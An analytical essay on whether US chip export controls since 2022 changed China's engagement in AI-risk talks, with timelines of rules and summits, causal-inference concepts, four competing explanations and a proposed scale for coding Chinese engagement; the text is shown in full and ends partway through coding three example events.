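# How to tell whether chip controls changed China's AI diplomacy

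## Chip controls, China's AI diplomacy and the question of cause

Chip controls are US export rules, introduced in October 2022, that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Since November 2026, they have also restricted China's remote use of such chips in other countries' data centres. Since the controls began, China's government has joined some international talks on the risks of AI. It also went two years without a formal round of talks with the United States before those talks resumed. Analysts disagree about whether the controls had much to do with any of this.

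On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and a day later China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Shenzhen, and China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The order of the dates can't show whether the new rule had no effect on that promise, pushed Xi to make it, or kept him from making a bigger one.

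### What the controls restrict

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Engineers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers against examples, and each round takes an enormous number of multiplications, most of which can run side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia leads the world in designing, handle this work much better than ordinary processors. AI developers link thousands of GPUs in data centres, first to train a model and then to run it for users. The GPUs also need high-bandwidth memory, which can supply them with data fast enough. A developer that cannot get this hardware has to train smaller models, wait longer or pay more.

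The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. A company needs a BIS licence to send a restricted chip to China, and BIS has usually presumed that it will refuse licences for the most advanced chips. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS also claims authority over foreign products that never enter the United States, if their makers relied on US designs, software or equipment. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gives China's military modernisation as the official reason for the rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

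BIS sorts chips by arithmetic, and it has changed the sum. The 2022 rule looked at a chip's raw power and at how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Within months Nvidia was selling cut-down versions for the Chinese market. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and adopted two measures, which Rhodium Group's *All In* sets out. Total processing performance (TPP) is, roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if

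- its TPP is at least 4,800, or
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Dividing that by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04, and the chip fails both tests. Nvidia then designed the H20, which passes with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so the H20 has its own entries in the table below.

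Chinese firms could also get around the controls by using chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how firms that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in data centres outside China, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going into any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 2,400 A100s by the arithmetic above, to companies headquartered in China. BIS maintains that the 2023 rules already forbade such rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. But Chinese firms had been renting for years, so it seems right to count the November 2026 rule as a tightening and not just a clarification.

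### The dates of the controls

The controls have tightened at some times and loosened at others. Here, a *tightening* is a dated change that reduces lawful Chinese access, and a *loosening* is one that increases it.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tightening |
| 17 October 2023 | New chip thresholds, more equipment, more countries | Tightening |
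| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, 140 additions to the list of restricted entities | Tightening |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of AI chips, by tiers of countries | Tightening on paper |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tightening |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Loosening |
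| July 2025 | US government tells Nvidia that it will license the H20 | Loosening |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule: controls extend to firms that restricted entities own by half or more | Tightening |
| 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, since extended to 10 January 2027 | Loosening |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 case by case | Loosening |
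| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule; new licence requirements for five third countries | Tightening |

Commerce Department documents settle most of these dates. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* confirms October 2022 and October 2023, and its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) confirms December 2024. For the Affiliates Rule, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the publication date as 30 September 2025 in one paragraph and 20 September in another. The 20th looks like a slip, since National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) says BIS issued the rule on the 29th, a day before publication. BIS's press release on the remote-access rule (2026) is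 dated 15 November, but Morrison Foerster put the filing on the 16th, and the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule that same day in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The dates of the H20 entries are less certain because BIS published no rule in either case. It wrote to Nvidia in April, and outsiders know the timing mainly from the company's announcements. The Affiliates Rule covers every kind of controlled export, not just chips, but it belongs in the table because many Chinese chip and AI firms are on the lists to which it applies.

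A single rule can also have several dates. BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022, but only some took effect that day, and they were published on the 13th, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The main chip rule of October 2023 took effect on 17 November, a month after its release, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The remote-access rule came into force on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The table gives the day each change became public, because Chinese officials can react to a rule as soon as they can read it. If news of a rule leaked earlier, they could have reacted before the date in the table.

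### The dates of the diplomacy

*Engagement* means observable Chinese participation in talks, statements or agreements on AI risk. *Willingness* means China's readiness to take part if the other side offers, which nobody outside the Chinese government can observe directly. The table lists only engagement.

| Date | Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Belt and Road Forum, Beijing | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles |
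| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, UK | China signs a joint declaration on AI risk, as does the United States |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden–Xi summit, Woodside, California | The two presidents agree to government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | First official US–China talks on AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
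| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | China signs the closing statement; the United States and the UK decline |
| 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | China issues a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a world AI organisation |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Beijing | Agreement to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | Agreement on a channel for AI safety |
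| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Discussion of AI safeguards; promise of more cooperation |

The table lists no joint US-China action on AI in the eighteen months between Lima and Beijing. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) counts a longer gap of two years without official talks on AI risk, from May 2024 to the restart in May 2026. Yet China signed the Paris statement and published its Shanghai plan during the eighteen months. Whatever stopped the talks with Washington did not stop China's AI diplomacy in general, and the talks also depended on Washington, so the gap can't be attributed simply to Chinese reluctance.

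The 2026 entries show little substance so far. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington summits, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the September agreement. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an understanding that humans must always have a part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) instead stressed the two leaders' differences and reported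 Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation. A summit listed in a table is therefore stronger evidence that people met and talked than of anything beyond that.

Comparing the tables turns up coincidences in timing. Xi's governance initiative was probably not a response to the October 2023 tightening, though he announced it one day later, because governments prepare such initiatives, and forums as large as the one where he announced it, long in advance. The Woodside summit took place after the October 2023 chip rule was released but before it took effect, so whether the summit came before or after the tightening depends on which date is used.

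### Counterfactual, confounder, mediator

Three ideas from the study of cause and effect do most of the work from here on.

Someone with a headache takes a pill, and an hour later the headache has gone. Did the pill cure it? That depends on how the person would have felt after an hour without the pill, and nobody will ever observe that hour. It is the *counterfactual*: what would have happened had the supposed cause been different and all else the same. For chip controls,

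effect of the controls = engagement that occurred − engagement that would have occurred under different controls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China attended three rounds of talks over some period and would have attended five without the controls. The effect of the controls is then two fewer rounds. An analyst can count the three rounds but has to argue for the five, so the estimate is only as good as that argument. It also depends on which "different controls" the analyst has in mind. A world without the remote-access rule of November 2026 differs little from the real one and is fairly easy to reason about. If the United States had never restricted chips at all, four years of trade policy, Chinese industrial policy and AI development might have gone differently, so confident claims about Chinese diplomacy in that world deserve some suspicion.

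A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, and so can make one appear to cause the other when it doesn't. For example, people who own snow shovels have higher heating bills than people who don't, because cold winters lead people both to buy shovels and to burn more fuel.

The trade truce between the United States and China may work in the same way. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) recounts that in November 2025 Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need. When both governments want a truce, US officials have a reason to loosen controls and Chinese officials have a reason to be agreeable on all issues, including AI talks. Loosening and engagement will then rise together even if no one in Beijing considered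 chips when deciding about the talks. This is a real concern because the trade and AI talks overlapped in people and timing. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, and their teams also discussed AI there. Within days the governments had agreed on the AI channel and extended the truce, and with it the expected suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

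Alarm about AI itself could mislead in the opposite direction. An administration that grows more worried about what AI can do has a reason both to restrict chips and to propose talks. If China accepts, the tighter controls will seem to have produced engagement when the same worry produced both. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule, and in May Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had described the coming talks as a way to keep powerful models from "non-state actors".

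A *mediator* is a variable on the path between cause and effect. Coffee late in the evening makes people tired the next day because they sleep less, so lost sleep is the mediator. A researcher who compared only people who had slept equally long would find that evening coffee does no harm, because the comparison rules out any difference in sleep. Similarly, chip controls may worsen general relations between Washington and Beijing, and worse relations may then end AI talks. An analyst who compares only periods of equally bad relations will miss that effect.

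The standard advice is to hold confounders constant and leave mediators alone, but these remedies conflict here because the general state of US–China relations is plausibly both. Bad relations make new controls more likely, and new controls make relations worse. Using the order of events can partly resolve this. The state of relations in the weeks before a rule can be a confounder but can't be a result of that rule, while the state of relations afterwards may well be a result. Even this approach breaks down when rules come every few months, because the weeks before one rule also follow another.

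No published study appears to have estimated the effect of chip controls on China's engagement over AI risk. The record is small for making such an estimate, with eleven changes in the controls and ten diplomatic occasions, all involving one country and several belonging to the same negotiation. There are only informed judgements. In 2023 Rhodium Group described the US government as assuming that diplomatic guardrails could contain the damage from tighter controls. After Shenzhen, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing had to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. If she is right, the controls gave Xi a reason to be warm towards Trump, but it would take separate evidence to show whether they also gave him a reason to talk about AI risk.

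## Three ways controls could affect Chinese engagement

Chip controls could anger Chinese officials so much that they stop discussing AI risk with Americans. They could also lead those officials to negotiate in the hope of getting the controls lifted. Over time, they might set Chinese AI back so far that Beijing fears American models and wants limits on them. A claim that the controls "affected" China's AI diplomacy could mean any of these, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

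Most people who have taken a side were arguing about what Washington should do next, many of them around the time of the May 2026 Beijing summit. Few were trying to explain what has happened since 2022. But their arguments still rest on claims about cause and effect, which need to be stated precisely enough that events could prove them wrong.

### Resentment

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, called for tighter chip controls and also supported safety dialogue with Chinese experts. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected in a response quoted by the website Domino Theory that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. He wrote that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make "technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

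Controls could affect Chinese engagement through how Americans talk about them as well as through what they restrict. If the public framing does the damage, a private letter from BIS to Nvidia, like the one that restricted the H20 in April 2025, should do less harm than a rule that officials announce with speeches about Chinese theft. If losing the chips does the damage, the speeches should hardly matter. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* gives the framing explanation some support, even though it defends the controls as a safety measure. It concedes that critics are right about some of the bad effects on engagement with Chinese counterparts, but blames those effects on researchers who misunderstand the controls. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* puts more weight on the restrictions themselves, which it says began with a narrow set of technologies and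 now cover large parts of the chip and computing industries.

Resentment can also take the form of suspicion about AI safety as a subject. Washington has justified its export controls and blacklists on national security grounds, so Chinese officials may expect it to use AI safety the same way. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Such suspicion could reduce engagement on AI risk even while general relations were good.

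Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if checking compliance through the chips themselves becomes useful for governing AI. Presumably China could not easily join such a scheme if it could neither get the chips nor trust them.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but has since changed his mind. In 2026 he spent eight days in China and had about 30 conversations on AI, in which people raised safety unprompted. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and could not help dialogue. He was fairly modest about his evidence, and his translator had cautioned him that an elite was discussing safety while the Communist Party had little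 willingness to do anything except accelerate.

Mallaby wants Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing that would keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, with both governments reviewing models before release. He wouldn't give up the controls unilaterally, but he calls loosening them "a trade worth considering" if it would secure that agreement. He also thinks that talks could begin with the controls still in place, so he does not claim that controls prevent dialogue, though people often cite him for the view that they damage it. His proposed trade would work only if Beijing wanted something from Washington enough to bargain for it.

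The resentment account would be much less plausible if a highly publicized tightening of controls came shortly before scheduled talks and China still sent its technical experts to discuss AI risk at length. A protest from the commerce ministry would be weak evidence either way, because ministries protest against most trade restrictions.

### Bargaining

*Linkage* means making progress on one issue conditional on another. If China's government wants advanced chips, it can link AI safety commitments to relief from the controls, but it has to attend the talks to do so. Tighter controls give it more to ask for, so attendance should rise or hold steady after a tightening. Discussion of AI risk should shrink, because the delegates have come to seek relief from the controls.

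Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has long sought an AI dialogue and sees it as a route to the technology it needs to catch up. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agrees with him, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), that the Chinese side was thinking about export controls when it came to Geneva in 2024. Singer adds that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal that year and should reject one again.

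On this account, China's attendance at talks is weak evidence that it cares about AI risk. Attendance should also depend on whether Beijing thinks it can get relief from the controls, because officials who are sure that Washington will never trade chips for anything have little reason to go to Geneva to ask for them. The US decisions to license the H20 and then to consider sales of the H200 probably made a trade look more likely. The incentive to bargain may therefore be strongest when US policy is unsettled, and weaker when everyone expects the controls to last.

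It is unclear how much China would value relief from the controls. Anthropic points to executives at Chinese AI companies who complain about a shortage of computing power, including one who called the impact of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge". But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, Washington has less to offer China than it may think.

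Mallaby's trade has the same problem. He thinks the controls slow China only "a bit", leaving it about six months behind. Washington would therefore lose little by giving them up, but this also suggests that Beijing would gain little from their removal. The trade makes sense only if Beijing values the chips more than Washington values withholding them. It could, since Chinese companies badly want computing power for commercial reasons that have little to do with who has the best model. According to Mallaby, McGuire answers that the restrictions will hold China back more as AI needs more computing power. If he is right, Washington would be giving up controls that are about to become more valuable.

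### The capability gap

The remaining argument is that controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, which widens the US lead in AI and makes serious talks or safety measures more likely. McGuire, Anthropic and Treasury Secretary Bessent all think a US lead helps, but they disagree about what it helps with.

McGuire predicts that much tighter controls could bring China to negotiate a binding agreement, but he doesn't claim that the controls have already produced serious engagement. He expects China to refuse any meaningful limit while it believes it can catch up, and he estimates that it is only eight months behind. He thinks "maximum pressure" through tighter controls could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. If Beijing then saw American AI as a profound threat to its security, he argues, it would have reason to negotiate even modest constraints on US capabilities.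 It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could be used to detect and punish cheating. Until then, he wants a dialogue limited to safety, with export controls off the agenda, though he doesn't expect it to change Chinese views.

Anthropic has a broader aim. It wants a US lead of 12 to 24 months, which it expects to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and more influence over AI safety in China. But much of its argument is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and make both governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable US lead could relieve that pressure on American companies without changing Chinese diplomacy, so better safety practice in the United States would not show that controls had increased Chinese engagement.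 Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its reasoning carefully.

Bessent's claim is the least precise of the three. During the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also said that the lead was why Beijing was interested (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*). He was comparing the present with a world in which China was far ahead, so we can infer little from it about a world in which China trails by three months instead of eight. Domino Theory noted that he also didn't specify what part export controls play in keeping the lead.

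By November he was saying that talks and competition would go on together. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected a new dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up an alert channel for serious AI incidents. Within a week BIS had issued the remote-access rule and credited his department with helping to write it, so he evidently did not think tighter controls ruled out talks.

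The obvious objection to all three is that a lagging state has good reason to refuse limits that would lock in its inferiority. McGuire himself notes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, argues that China takes AI's risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has said that Beijing has "already rejected" slowing the most advanced development, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

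The strength of the reply depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the best American model scores 100 and the best Chinese model 70. China would probably refuse a freeze that held both countries at those scores. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the Americans now and let China catch up, so China might well accept it. McGuire's "modest constraints on US capabilities" sound closer to the ceiling. But it is hard to see why Washington, with a commanding lead and little to fear, would agree to limit itself. Alert channels and exchanges of testing methods don't limit either country's capabilities, so a lagging China could easily accept them. Their existence is therefore poor evidence that the American lead changed Beijing's mind.

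The capability-gap account is also hard to test against the past because it depends on several steps, all of which must hold. Anthropic believes the gap in computing power is growing, and cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also says that Chinese models have stayed close through smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the lead in models has not widened much, then under this account the controls should have had little effect on engagement so far. Anyone who credits this mechanism for the 2026 talks would first have to show that Beijing saw the gap growing.

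### Little difference

On 13 November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, Mark MacCarthy predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that Washington would tighten the controls and that the AI talks planned for the following week would probably go ahead. Within a week, the remote-access rule and the Shenzhen meeting had confirmed both predictions.

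MacCarthy argues that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems, because Washington could exploit that dependence. They would rather use weaker chips from Huawei for a while. On that view, relief from the controls is worth little to Beijing, so there is little to bargain over. Beijing could still resent the controls, since people can take offence at being refused something they did not plan to buy.

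China may also have its own reasons to discuss AI risk. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao describes new Chinese guidance on models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. A government worried about these risks might want to discuss them with Washington regardless of its chip supply.

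MacCarthy's forecast came true, but someone who believed in bargaining could have made the same one. Nor would a long record of unchanged attendance prove that the controls had no influence, because two influences can cancel out. A toy calculation shows how. Suppose Beijing attends a round of talks when

*S* + *p* × *R* > *C*,

where *S* is the benefit it expects from discussing AI risk, *R* is the value of relief from the controls, *p* is the chance of getting that relief, and *C* is the political cost of turning up. Let *S* be 2, *p* 0.2, *R* 10 and *C* 3. The left side comes to 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is more than 3, so China attends.

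If Washington then tightens the controls, there is more relief to ask for, so *R* rises to 15, and attending looks more humiliating, so *C* rises to 4. The left side is now 5, and China still attends by the same margin as before. An observer would see no change, although China's incentive to bargain and its resentment had both grown. If *C* had risen to 6, China would have stayed at home, unless Beijing had also put the chance of relief, *p*, at 0.4, which would have raised the left side to 8. A widening capability gap would work mainly through *S*, and over a much longer period. The numbers are made up, but the dependence on *p* is plausible, and it means that the same rule could discourage engagement under a president who never bargains over chip controls and encourage it under one who might.

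### What each account predicts

The people quoted above stated few of the predictions in this table explicitly, but most follow from their arguments. The first four rows describe what should happen after controls tighten, provided Washington is still offering talks. In the last column, "gap" means the capability-gap account.

| Observation | Resentment | Bargaining | Capability gap | Little difference | Cannot separate |
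|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Falls: China postpones or cancels | Holds or rises while relief seems possible | No change at first; may rise if the US lead widens | No change | Gap and little difference in the short run; bargaining too, if attendance merely holds |
| Delegation make-up | Lower rank, fewer technical experts | Diplomats and trade officials with authority to deal | More technical and security experts as the lead widens | Depends on the topic, not on the controls | Resentment and bargaining, if all one sees is a lack of experts |
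| Agenda | Complaints about controls, little on risk | Requests for relief, with safety commitments as payment | More on limits for the most powerful models | Same mix as before | Resentment and bargaining, if all one sees is complaints |
| Talks with third countries | Steady or rising if the anger is at Washington alone | No change, since third countries can't lift US controls | More support for rules that would bind the leader | No change | Bargaining and little difference; resentment too, if these talks hold steady |
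| Behaviour after a loosening | Recovers, perhaps slowly | Rises if the loosening was part of a trade; may fall if it came free | No change at first; less interest in limits if the lead shrinks | No change | Resentment and a successful trade; gap and little difference in the short run |

Complaints about export controls are probably the easiest evidence to misread, because a resentful delegation and a bargaining one will both make them. A bargaining delegation should also have something to offer, such as a safety commitment it would make if Washington licensed certain chips. Complaints with no offer fit resentment better, though a negotiator may also begin with a grievance and keep the offer for later.

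Combinations of rows distinguish the accounts better than any single row does. If China stops meeting American officials after a tightening but keeps discussing AI risk with European governments, resentment towards Washington explains this well, while the other accounts can't easily explain it. High attendance with an agenda focused on chips suggests bargaining. If attendance, experts and agenda all stay the same, the little-difference view becomes somewhat more likely, but so does the possibility that opposite effects have cancelled out.

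The third-country row depends on an assumption about how far resentment spreads. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety. If so, the damage would extend to meetings that Washington does not run, and Chinese engagement should fall there too. This differs from the table's prediction, so a supporter of the resentment account should choose between the two before looking at the record.

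Loosening the controls without asking for anything in return would be a useful test because the two accounts predict opposite effects on engagement. If resentment of the controls was holding China back, engagement should rise as the resentment eases. But if China came to talks only to ask for chips, it has less reason to come once it has them, unless it hopes for more. A loosening that is part of a wider deal is less informative because both accounts then predict more engagement, which a general improvement in relations would also produce.

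### Quick reactions and slow effects

Beijing can react to an announcement within days, by summoning an ambassador or calling off a meeting. Anger should be strongest then, and an attempt to bargain might appear within weeks. Other effects take years. Developers need time to feel a shortage of chips, and it takes longer still for weaker Chinese models to visibly widen the American lead. The value of relief from the controls may also change slowly. If Huawei's chips improve, Beijing will have less reason each year to make concessions for Nvidia's.

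Controls could also do slow harm by reducing contact between experts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, helped by earlier contact between the two sides. A lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. If chip controls led to fewer meetings between American and Chinese AI specialists in 2023, the harm might only become visible years later, when both governments wanted a technical agreement and few of their experts knew each other.

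Repeated tightening can also make the effect of controls harder to detect. The first rule, in October 2022, may have shocked Chinese officials, but by the remote-access rule of November 2026 they had lived with restrictions for four years and may have expected more. A mild reaction to the newest rule might mean that controls don't matter much to them, or that they had already given up on American goodwill.

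Slow effects are harder to separate from other changes over the same years. The Korea Times cites the research group Concordia AI's finding that the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. In those ten months, Washington loosened some controls and tightened others, relations with Beijing improved, and AI models became much more capable. Any of these changes, or the Chinese government, could have led Chinese researchers to write more about safety.

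## Measuring Chinese engagement and the rival causes

Two governments meet only if both want to. If the United States stops inviting Chinese officials, the number of meetings falls even if China is as willing to talk as before. The number of meetings is therefore a poor measure of China's willingness to discuss AI risk.

### Invitations and willingness

In November 2024 the United States hosted a meeting in San Francisco of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies set up to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. It did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Days earlier, Biden and Xi had reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in Lima. Scoring engagement by attendance would make China look keen in Lima and uninterested in San Francisco within the same week, even though the difference came from the American guest list.

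Chinese experts were also trying to create an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the effort to the months after the 2023 Bletchley summit. Several Chinese panellists endorsed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and competing groups then tried to become the official body. In September, the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a Chinese network of this kind. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. The planning began well before the San Francisco meeting, so China's missing invitation to that meeting can't have started the effort, though it may have added some urgency.

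CnAISDA is fairly direct evidence that influential people in China wanted to take part in these meetings. In mid-2025 it had no staff or budget of its own that outsiders could identify, its website was only in English, and its main job was to represent China abroad. CnAISDA is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mostly to get a place in global discussions, but they could not establish exactly how the two are related.

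The Americans may also have left China out for an ordinary reason. In November 2024 China had no national institute to invite. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that China had not joined the intergovernmental statement at the AI summit in Seoul six months earlier. A US official could have concluded that China had already opted out.

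A little arithmetic shows how far meetings and willingness can diverge. If the two governments decide independently,

chance of a meeting = chance that Washington is willing × chance that Beijing is willing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing is willing to meet 80% of the time throughout, while Washington's willingness falls from 90% to 20%. The chance of a meeting then falls from 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, less than a quarter of what it was, even though Beijing's willingness has not changed.

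A better measure would be the share of offers that China accepted. But according to Geopolitechs, the Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks for over a year after Trump returned to office in January 2025. With almost no offers to count for most of 2025, the acceptance rate can't be used to judge whether China would have agreed to talks. Governments also sound each other out privately and tend not to send invitations they expect the other side to turn down, so the public record will contain fewer refusals than there were.

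Chip controls can also prevent meetings without changing Beijing's willingness to meet. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions in CnAISDA, is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Singer and colleagues warned that the listing could make it harder to contact CnAISDA's members. If American experts stay away for that reason, the controls have reduced engagement, but the experts' absence is not evidence of Chinese resentment.

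### A scale for engagement

Attendance is also a crude measure because delegations can do very different things once they arrive. The scale below has six steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What China does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | An offer on record that China declined, cancelled or ignored |
| 1 | Attends | Officials took part |
| 2 | Sends technical experts | At least one delegate's work is building, testing or securing AI models |
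| 3 | Discusses specific risks | Chinese delegates raised a named risk, or answered at some length when others did |
| 4 | Signs a statement | China endorsed a text that at least one other government also endorsed |
| 5 | Accepts an obligation | China promised a definite action, so that others could tell whether it kept the promise |

If nobody made China an offer, the entry should be blank. San Francisco is blank because a zero would record a Chinese refusal when the United States had decided not to make an offer.

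China can also reach a high step without passing through the lower ones. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons is a step 4, but two presidents reached it without needing AI engineers to take part. It is therefore better to record a yes or no for every step than to record only the highest. It is also better not to average the step numbers, because the difference between steps 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between steps 4 and 5.

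Each entry should also record who proposed the meeting, who was invited and who declined, and the source for this information. Companies need a separate column, because a company's promise doesn't commit the state. In 2024, China's government stayed out of the Seoul statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version, according to Singer and colleagues. The domestic signatures may still be some evidence of the government's attitude, since a ministry guides the industry group that organised that version.

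### Coding three events

Bletchley, Geneva and the Washington summit of September 2026 show how the scale works, and where two careful people could fill it in differently.

| Event | Who made the offer | Attends | Sends experts | Discusses specific risks | Signs a statement | Accepts an obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | Yes | Disputable | Yes | Yes | No |
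| Geneva, May 2024 | Agreed by both presidents at Woodside | Yes | Probably not | Disputable | No | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Disputable | Disputable | Disputable |

The Bletchley summit is the easiest case to code. Britain invited China despite domestic controversy, and China signed a declaration acknowledging that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could cause catastrophic harm. Coders could still disagree about whether the Chinese government "sent" the prominent Chinese AI scientists who took part, because that depends on how they regard academics with close ties to the state.

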